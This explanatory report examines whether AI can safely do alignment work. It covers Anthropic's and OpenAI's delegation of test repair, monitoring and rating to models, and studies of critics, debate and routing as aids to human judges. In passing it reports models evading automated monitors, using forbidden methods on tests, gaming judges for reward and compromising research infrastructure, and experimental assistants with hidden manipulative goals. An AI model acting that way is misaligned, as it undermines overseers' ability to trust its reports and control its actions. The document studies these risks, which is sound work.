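Some researchers accept most of these risks and still want AI to do much of the work of making AI safe. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, makes this case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. If AI speeds up the development of more capable models while safety work depends on a small number of people, he expects them to run out of time. His goal is an "alignment MVP", an AI that does alignment research safely and at least as well as the best human experts. He separates this from "hand-off", where people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the quality of the work. With an alignment MVP, people might still review the research as it appears and step in when they find a problem.

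Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" research, they can see whether a clear measure improves. In what he calls normal science, they can test hypotheses by experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to think the work through. He is optimistic about delegating to AI the work that experiments or formal methods can check. AI could then do a great deal of it, including research on better ways to check conceptual work. He also thinks the plan could plausibly fail, because the models might work against it or people might not give it enough time and money.

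Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has pursued a similar goal since 2023, when he co-led a team at OpenAI that aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. According to Transformer, he doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, argue for delegating problems with a measurable outcome, so that people have more time for vaguer ones.

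Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer that AI companies fear humanity will get "left in the dust" unless they hand safety work to AI. But he warns that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, since doing so would lower their reward. This pressure to delegate could also lead a company to skip the checks that make delegation safe.

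Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no model tries to sabotage it. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Models may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Because copies of one model share their training, their errors are likely to be more alike than those of separate human teams.

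Shared assumptions matter when researchers combine many studies. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe, and each of ten papers reports a result twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be little stronger evidence than one paper, which would lower the chance only to about 11%. Researchers who treated the papers as independent would then be far too confident, even if each paper were sound.

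The two sides mainly disagree about whether success on work that people can check carries over to work that they can't. Carlsmith thinks that researchers can learn a lot by studying how models' behaviour generalises, provided the models aren't deceiving them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure this transfer without being able to judge the harder task. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Developers can always test capability against outside measures such as revenue, the reader argues, and can try again after a failure.

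Anthropic's experiment gives some support to the critics. The agents' idea did very well on small models but had no detectable benefit on a production model, so success didn't carry over even between two tasks that people could score. The researchers discovered this only because they could score both. They also conclude that designing good tests is now the hard part of such research. METR found in November 2026 that none of the AI evaluations designed by the models it tested were useful, so for now people still need to design the tests.

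Some of the disagreement can be tested with experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use AI to hide errors in research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving models research projects that people have already finished, so the right conclusions are known, but that the models have never seen. Both tests would give developers a measured detection rate to replace the assumed 80%.

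## What AI developers have already handed to their models

AI companies have already delegated some of the disputed tasks to their models, which repair tests, rate work and monitor other models. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies themselves, which describe parts of it in research posts and in system cards, the documents in which developers explain how they tested a model before release.

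### A model that helped to repair its own tests

Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, according to its *System Card* (2026). Such infrastructure typically includes the programs that give a model its tasks, run its answers and record its scores. Staff also used Opus 4.6 to analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

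Anthropic acknowledges the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic does "not believe this presented a significant risk with Opus 4.6", because it considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own and found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.

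The lack of evidence is less reassuring if the model helped repair the infrastructure used to search for it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has such aims, and that intact tests would detect them 80% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the chance to about 0.2%. If a misaligned model could use its access to halve the tests' detection rate, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 0.6%. Outside testing helps if it runs on systems the model hasn't touched. The UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs all tested Opus 4.6.

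Ordinary bias is probably a more likely problem than sabotage. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks, but a faulty test program fails five of its correct solutions and passes five wrong ones. The errors cancel out, so the model scores 60. Engineers in a hurry tend to investigate surprising failures, so they find and fix the five unfair ones, and the score rises to 65 although the model hasn't changed. A person repairing the tests alone could make the same mistake, but a model that helps with the repairs makes it easier to accept a fix without understanding it. Anthropic warns that teams under time pressure "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". In the company's experiment with nine automated alignment researchers, people could catch the agents' shortcuts because they had the correct answers, but nobody has correct answers for checking a test repair.

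Anthropic also trained Opus 4.6 partly with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge rates the model's responses in place of a person.

Anthropic had Claude compare several models' results on its evaluations of autonomous research. Claude found gaps in their infrastructure, including grading failures. It also noticed that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden methods in two parts of a test about speeding up code. Staff had found the same fault in its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by reading transcripts themselves. Anthropic concluded that the gaps didn't change its overall assessment, partly because it had run each test 30 times. It plans to use Claude more for this kind of checking.

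People still decided whether to release Opus 4.6. Three teams tested it for dangerous abilities, a separate team criticised their report, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the company's safety policy, made the decision. But these two could only weigh the results they received. One result is directly relevant to handing work to models. Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors, though Anthropic didn't consider the level concerning.

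### Biologists at the threshold

Anthropic still relied heavily on people to assess one danger threshold, which concerns help with biological weapons. In one trial, experts with PhD-level training used the model to work out a difficult virology procedure, and Anthropic counted the critical errors in their plans, out of a possible 18. Fewer errors mean the model is more helpful and therefore more dangerous. The company had run similar trials with earlier models.

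| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

On these figures, Opus 4.6 helped experts less than Opus 4.5 did. But the more time a model's users had, the higher it ranked, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.5 was more helpful or its users just had an extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the difference.

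The trial was too crude to rank two of the models, but it was still adequate for the decision at hand. Anthropic's level of concern was an average below 1.8 errors, and none of the models came near it. The company had lowered the level from 4.5 after consulting experts, but Opus 4.6 would have passed under either rule.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic had no such margin on a second threshold, which it calls AI R&D-4. A model crosses it when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic must then make a detailed case that it has dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals.

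Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have been strong evidence that a model was below this threshold, but Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether three months of improvements to the surrounding tools could enable Opus 4.6 to replace such a researcher.

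| Answer | At first | After Anthropic followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely with improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had given the more worrying answers. Several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, so the company had some reason to follow up. It said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

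Following up on just the high answers could only lower the count, because it would miss any of the other eleven who had a harder threshold in mind. The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from the staff and all had said no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have said yes (at 95% confidence).

Anthropic called its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it expected that models in the near future would probably cross it. As a precaution, it wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, the kind of report that crossing the threshold would have required.

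### METR's objections

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR examined that argument and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies the survey's lowest available answer, "below 50%", as a serious flaw. If all the staff had put the chance that the model could replace a researcher at 40%, the unanimous result would have been the same as if they had all put it at zero. METR recommends offering an answer such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

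The survey's wording may also have pushed staff towards low answers. Its title referred to the threshold, and staff read in its opening that their answers were a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers this framing and the selective follow-up minor problems. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of those conversations.

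METR doubts self-reports because programmers in its own randomised trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. People who disagree this widely about how much the model helps them may not be good at predicting what it could do after three months of improvements.

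The argument also did not cover the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing any researcher. This could happen if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR wants companies to track such a speed-up directly, for instance through spending on research or the efficiency of algorithms over time.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

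This outside evidence came too late to inform the release. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in early February, and METR sent the company its finished review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. A model used only inside the company produces no evidence from public use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used its August risk report to disclose one such model and to raise its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

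Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its research-automation review, including the survey questions, but a confidentiality agreement let Anthropic veto the review's publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. For an earlier review, METR received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report (METR, 2026). According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so.

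Disagreement about staff productivity can change how close a danger appears. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed. The Redwood post estimates that it would take about a fivefold acceleration of people's labour. If the fourfold gain in the title were real and measured the same thing, AI progress would be far from doubling its pace by Anthropic's estimate and close to it by Redwood's.

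### An automation index rated by the model it measures

In September 2026 Anthropic replaced some of this guesswork with a regular measurement, an index that appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for it on the grounds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

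The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

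Anthropic had Claude models rate how much Claude had contributed, based on internal records such as Slack messages. The headline figure of 26% depends on where the models draw the line between AL3 and AL4, which is a matter of degree. Suppose 90% of the work is at these two levels, and the models rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 but no AL4 tasks as AL3. The true share that Claude led would then be about 19%.

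This kind of error is a weaker explanation for the increase since February, because a constant error would have inflated the February figure too. But some of the increase could come from a change in the rater, if a newer Claude rated the August records and was more likely than an older one to credit AI.

Anthropic could validate the index by having staff rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then using kappa to measure how well the two sets of ratings agree. Agreement would be only partly reassuring, because the people who did the work may misjudge AI's share of it. Raters who hadn't done the work but had access to the records would be a better check. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics such as these.

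### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic has also handed over most of the work of watching its agents. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

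A second system reviews activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. The staff who read those 50 can tell whether an alarm was justified, but not what the monitors missed. If only 0.1% of the other flagged transcripts contained something serious, people would miss about 100 such cases a week, twice as many as they read. Staff would need to read about 3,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one. They would still not see serious behaviour that the system never flagged, which becomes more likely as models get better at avoiding automated monitors.

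A monitor also has to run everywhere it's needed. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these filters didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's platforms for collecting human feedback, where about 50,000 people with access exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself.

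As Claude writes more code, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. Any further gain has to come from quicker review, so a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to let AI do the reviewing too.

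### OpenAI marks its agents' work

OpenAI published its own figures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour.

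OpenAI measured the agents' success with what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that sorts completed tasks by outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI estimated by how long a task would take a person.

The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and these are unlikely to be a random selection. If researchers give agents 100 tasks, and 48 of the 60 with a clear outcome succeed, the reported success rate is 80%. The true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if every unclear task failed, to 88%, if every one succeeded. Tasks that require judgement are probably common among those left out, so the figures are least informative about the abilities METR found weakest. The rate can also rise even if the agents don't improve, as researchers learn which tasks to give them.

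In the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI discloses this, and its definition of an intern allows for human direction. But a developer who compared two models by this success rate would partly be measuring how well researchers had helped each one.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Its data on how researchers use agents fit this account, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The company made these measurements itself, and anyone repeating them would need access to its internal records. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

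### Evidence that slowed a successor

OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 also contains the best example of people stopping work on a successor model even when AI does much of that work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company was responding to an actual break-in, so this is evidence that people will act on an incident, but not that tests would have caught the problem.

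The events of 7 August are closer to a working evaluation. After preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in OpenAI's safety rules, the company required its researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. A danger threshold requires this kind of action before the evidence is certain.

The restriction slowed work on one model more than it slowed the company as a whole. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI notes that when new controls block one use of computing power, researchers will find others.

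When OpenAI released its figures on how AI is accelerating its own work, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

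## Giving human judges AI help

A developer whose staff can't keep up with what its models produce could hand the judging to AI as well, or it could leave the decision with a person and use AI to help that person judge better. Researchers have tried four main ways to give this help. An AI can point out flaws in the work, two AIs can argue for opposite answers, an AI can split the task into parts that a person can check, or a program can choose between the person's answer and the AI's on each item.

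AI help that makes people more accurate may still not be worth having, because the AI might do better alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, although the reviewers found no clear effect either way in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, the AI is more often the better of the two.

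### Pointing out flaws

A critic is an AI that reads a piece of work and lists what it thinks is wrong, so that a person can check each point. This helps because confirming a flaw is usually quicker than finding it. OpenAI's CriticGPT did this for computer code in 2024. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that CriticGPT improved individual people's judgement, but that a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

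A critic can also make several judges think alike. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who rely on one critique may provide little more than one opinion, so their agreement can make the rating look more certain than it is.

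Recchia and colleagues tested simple kinds of help using GPT-4, which is now outdated. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, 192 people answered hard questions and could discuss them with the model, which got 75% of them right on its own. Half of the people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model got wrong.

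In another experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. Some also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

The researchers also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that much of the gain came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

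An AI can also warn a person during a conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while chatting with an AI assistant. In two of these, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but couldn't block anything. Assistants with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

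The warden also cast doubt on honest assistants, and lowered the share of people who made the right decision with them by 8.6 percentage points. It would therefore prevent about 35 bad decisions in 100 conversations with manipulative assistants and cause about nine in 100 conversations with honest ones. If fewer than about one assistant in five is manipulative, the warden would cause more bad decisions than it prevents. These decisions are not all equally harmful. For example, some people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder offered to send it the files it needed instead.

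A trusted predecessor could act as a warden for people testing its successor, since the warden doesn't have to be the stronger model. But these assistants were only following instructions to deceive, like the opponents in Engels and colleagues' oversight games.

### Letting two AIs argue

A critic's mistakes can mislead the person it is helping. In a debate, an opponent tries to expose those mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, with two equally capable AIs as the debaters. Engels and colleagues also used it as one of their games.

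To see why this could work, suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, which the judge has no time to follow. One of them must state the intermediate result after step 512. The mistake is in the first half if its opponent disputes that number, and in the second half if its opponent accepts it. They keep halving the disputed steps in this way, and after ten rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check. An AI that makes a false claim loses, whatever the length of the calculation, if its opponent can find the mistake.

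Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) set out the general form of this argument in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. An answer is correct if its defender can make an opening argument and then answer every possible reply from the opponent, so that the judge's check of the whole exchange supports the answer. A problem is in the class P if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. In theory, a judge who can solve only problems in P can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a long enough debate. PSPACE limits the memory needed to solve a problem but not the time, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than P.

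Lechner and colleagues doubt that AI will have this kind of advantage over people. According to a widely held conjecture, a standard theoretical computer can efficiently simulate any physical one, so even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest of these problems. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned patterns in the cases found in nature. The judge may therefore lack facts as well as reasoning power. A debate can reduce a long argument to the claim that a certain kind of protein usually folds in a certain way, but a judge who doesn't know whether the claim is true still can't decide who is right.

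They also point out that a developer has to train the debaters, which don't know in advance how the judge will decide. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes under a perfect judge before it learned to answer correctly. If the judge decides k debates wrongly, the learner's mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. If a learner is instead shown the answers directly, and k of them are wrong, its mistakes grow roughly in proportion to k alone. A judge who is wrong only occasionally can therefore produce a model that is wrong much more often. Having the AIs compete can also slow learning. In one constructed example, opposing debaters get half their answers wrong, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. These are proofs about simplified learners, so they show what can go wrong in training but not how often it does with language models.

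### What happens in real debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments, in which debate worked best when the judge lacked facts that the debaters had. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Without such a text, weaker AI judges in a 2024 study didn't consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. This partly answers the objection about missing facts, but only for facts that the debaters can look up in a document that settles the question.

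Carro and colleagues then tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement in each pair and another for the false one, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Before and after reading a debate, people chose which statement they believed.

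The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Consultancy didn't help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but people started below the 50% that guessing would achieve, partly because the researchers had deliberately given about half of them a mistaken belief about the topic. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The result is good evidence that debate can correct a false belief, but weak evidence that people can then be relied on to find the truth. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be due to chance.

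Debate was less reliable when the judge was an AI. Among judges that the researchers hadn't given a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. Most AI judges showed no gain comparable to people's. A developer who replaces the human judge with an older model can't assume that debate will work as well.

Developers could also use the judge's decisions to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made the models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced cheating for reward compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Neither study settles whether debaters would learn to exploit human judges in the same way.

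### Splitting the task

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge parts of it. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which an AI states the overall goal and divides the task into smaller questions. It answers each question several times and measures its confidence by how often the answers agree. It then fills in the answers it is confident about, which the person can edit, and leaves the other questions to the person. Finally, it combines the answers, or divides the unresolved questions further, and the person reviews the result.

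*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested a similar method, which helped when a task split naturally into independent parts. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that people could research online, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because they come from small sets of questions on which the AI was least confident.

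The method didn't help at all with detecting deception. The AI split a conversation into questions about its content, such as whether the gardening advice was correct, and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A person can answer every such question correctly and still miss the deception. This matters for judging whether a new model is safe, because the AI that writes the questions may leave out the most important one.

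Splitting a question into smaller ones also fails if the AI does nearly all the work. On a test of cultural knowledge, Shi and colleagues found that the AI had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers. In another case, three people had to identify a Danish film director from clues about birth years. The AI's final answer was right, but people saw only its smaller questions and partial answers. Each person relied on a different partial answer and named a different wrong director.

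### What people can add to an AI's judgement

AI help is most valuable when people and AI make different mistakes, which researchers call complementarity. Shi and colleagues measured complementarity on 3,957 items from eight sets of tasks, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction, or whether a factual claim was true. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. Three people judged each item alone, three judged it with one kind of help, and three judged it with another. The researchers used the most common answer in each group.

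People alone were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They were often right on different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The researchers call the 12.7% of items that only people got right the "opportunity", because a person could correct the AI on these. They call the 15.5% that only the AI got right the "risk", because a person could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it, would score the AI's 65.3% plus the 12.7% opportunity, or 78.0%. It beats the better of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. If either is zero, combining the person and the AI can't help, because one of them already gets right every item that the other does.

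People and the AI were both wrong on 22.0% of items. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 13.0% (0.375 × 0.347). The extra overlap reduced the opportunity from 21.7% to 12.7%.

People were still more useful partners for Sonnet than another AI was. On the held-out test items, always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's judgements would score 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet's and people's. People were less accurate than either model overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets. A developer who chose Sonnet's partner by accuracy alone would therefore have picked Gemini, the less useful one. The same problem applies to choosing members for a panel of AI judges.

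People probably have less opportunity to correct the AI on many ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose tasks on which a model had scored below 70%. The opportunity also can't be larger than the AI's error rate. If a later model is right on 95% of items, people can correct it on at most 5%, and those are likely to be hard for people too.

### How help can weaken the check

Shi and colleagues gave people two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three answers, each with a short reason. To discourage people from just accepting the model's top answer, the researchers put the answers in random order and didn't show how confident the model was. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help to the accuracy of the model that helped them. Some of its figures are calculated from those the researchers published.

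| | Alone, against Sonnet | With Sonnet's suggestions | Alone, against Gemini | With Gemini's task splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People right when the AI was right | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| People right when the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Score of a perfect chooser | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

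Task splitting made people more accurate on average but reduced what they could add to the AI. The AI was right on most items, so people gained more by agreeing with it when it was right than they lost by agreeing with it when it was wrong. Someone who copied all of Sonnet's answers would score 65.3%, better than the people who worked alone, but would never correct any of Sonnet's mistakes.

People over-relied on the AI even when its suggestions included the right answer. On a test of deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one item, an assistant had given advice that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet gave a plausible reason for calling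 the claim truthful, and two of the three people who saw its suggestions agreed.

The effects varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on factual questions, possibly because Sonnet couldn't search the web when writing them. On detailed instructions that were unsafe for a household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggestions and to 84.9% with task splitting.

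The researchers collected the judgements with and without AI help in separate rounds, and their records don't show whether they assigned people at random. This is an important weakness, because some of the difference could come from who took part in each round. But with help, accuracy fell on the items the AI got wrong and rose on those it got right. Over-reliance would produce that pattern, whereas recruiting better or worse judges would be unlikely to.

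In the May study, Xu and colleagues gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They clearly improved on items the model had got right, by 17.4 percentage points. Their 5.3-point improvement on items it had got wrong could be chance.

The May result is less worrying than the October one because people in the May study didn't get worse at correcting the AI. The studies used different tasks and models, and the May study tested help only where the AI was unsure, so people may have had less reason to defer to it. Both found that people benefited mainly by accepting correct suggestions. The same researcher led both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

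### Choosing between the person and the AI

A developer can avoid influencing people by collecting their answers and the AI's separately, then having a program choose between them. This is called routing. The simplest router uses the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence falls below some threshold. Another compares the AI's confidence with the person's.

Routing improves on the AI only if it sends people more items from the opportunity than from the risk:

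accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity items sent to people − risk items sent to people

If a router had sent a random fifth of the items in the October study to people, it would have corrected 2.5% of answers and changed 3.1% from right to wrong, lowering accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. To raise accuracy, a router has to pick out the items where the AI is likely to be wrong and the person right.

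Confidence is a weak guide to whether to rely on people or AI. Shi and colleagues found that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time for Sonnet, 68% for Gemini and 64% for the groups of people, where chance would be 50%. They then tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items in each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of people or AI, whichever was more accurate. Some combinations improved accuracy, but most gains were far smaller than those from always choosing correctly between the two.

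Routers did worst on safety. Three routers that worked in different ways all missed the same 59% of the corrections people could have made on the tests of deception, sabotage and unsafe instructions, compared with 3% to 4% on the other tests. One reason is that a model can be consistently wrong. On 39 unsafe-instruction items that people had got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a router that relied on consistency kept those answers.

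Xu and colleagues' best router was right on 69.3% of test items, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone and 49.9% for people. The 0.4-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The opportunity was also smaller than in the October study, at 8.9% of items. When the AI is 19 points more accurate than people, there is rarely a good reason for a router to overrule it.

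### Help in comparing a predecessor with its successor

None of these experiments had people compare a model with its successor. The closest, one of the eight sets in the October study, had people choose between two AI replies to the same message. The right answer was the reply the original user had preferred. On the test items, people alone chose it 46.1% of the time, people with suggestions 50.2%, people with task splitting 44.7%, and Sonnet alone 53.4%.

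When people and Sonnet disagreed about two nearly identical replies, people were right on 42 items and Sonnet on 25. When they disagreed about other pairs, Sonnet was right on 75 and people on 28. This may suggest that it is worth asking people about small differences, such as those between two checkpoints. But the people in the study may have failed to match the original user's preference because they didn't see the earlier conversation, which that user had seen. One user's preference is also a poor substitute for the ground truth.

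AI help can lead people to rank two models wrongly if it helps them catch a larger share of one model's errors than of the other's. Suppose a predecessor makes errors in 20% of its outputs and a worse successor in 25%. If people alone catch half of each model's errors, they will see errors in 10% and 12.5% of outputs and rank the models correctly. If an AI critic raises the detection rate to 80% for the predecessor but only 60% for the successor, perhaps because it shares some of the successor's blind spots, people will see errors in 16% and 15% of outputs. They will then prefer the successor, even though the critic helped them catch more errors in both models.

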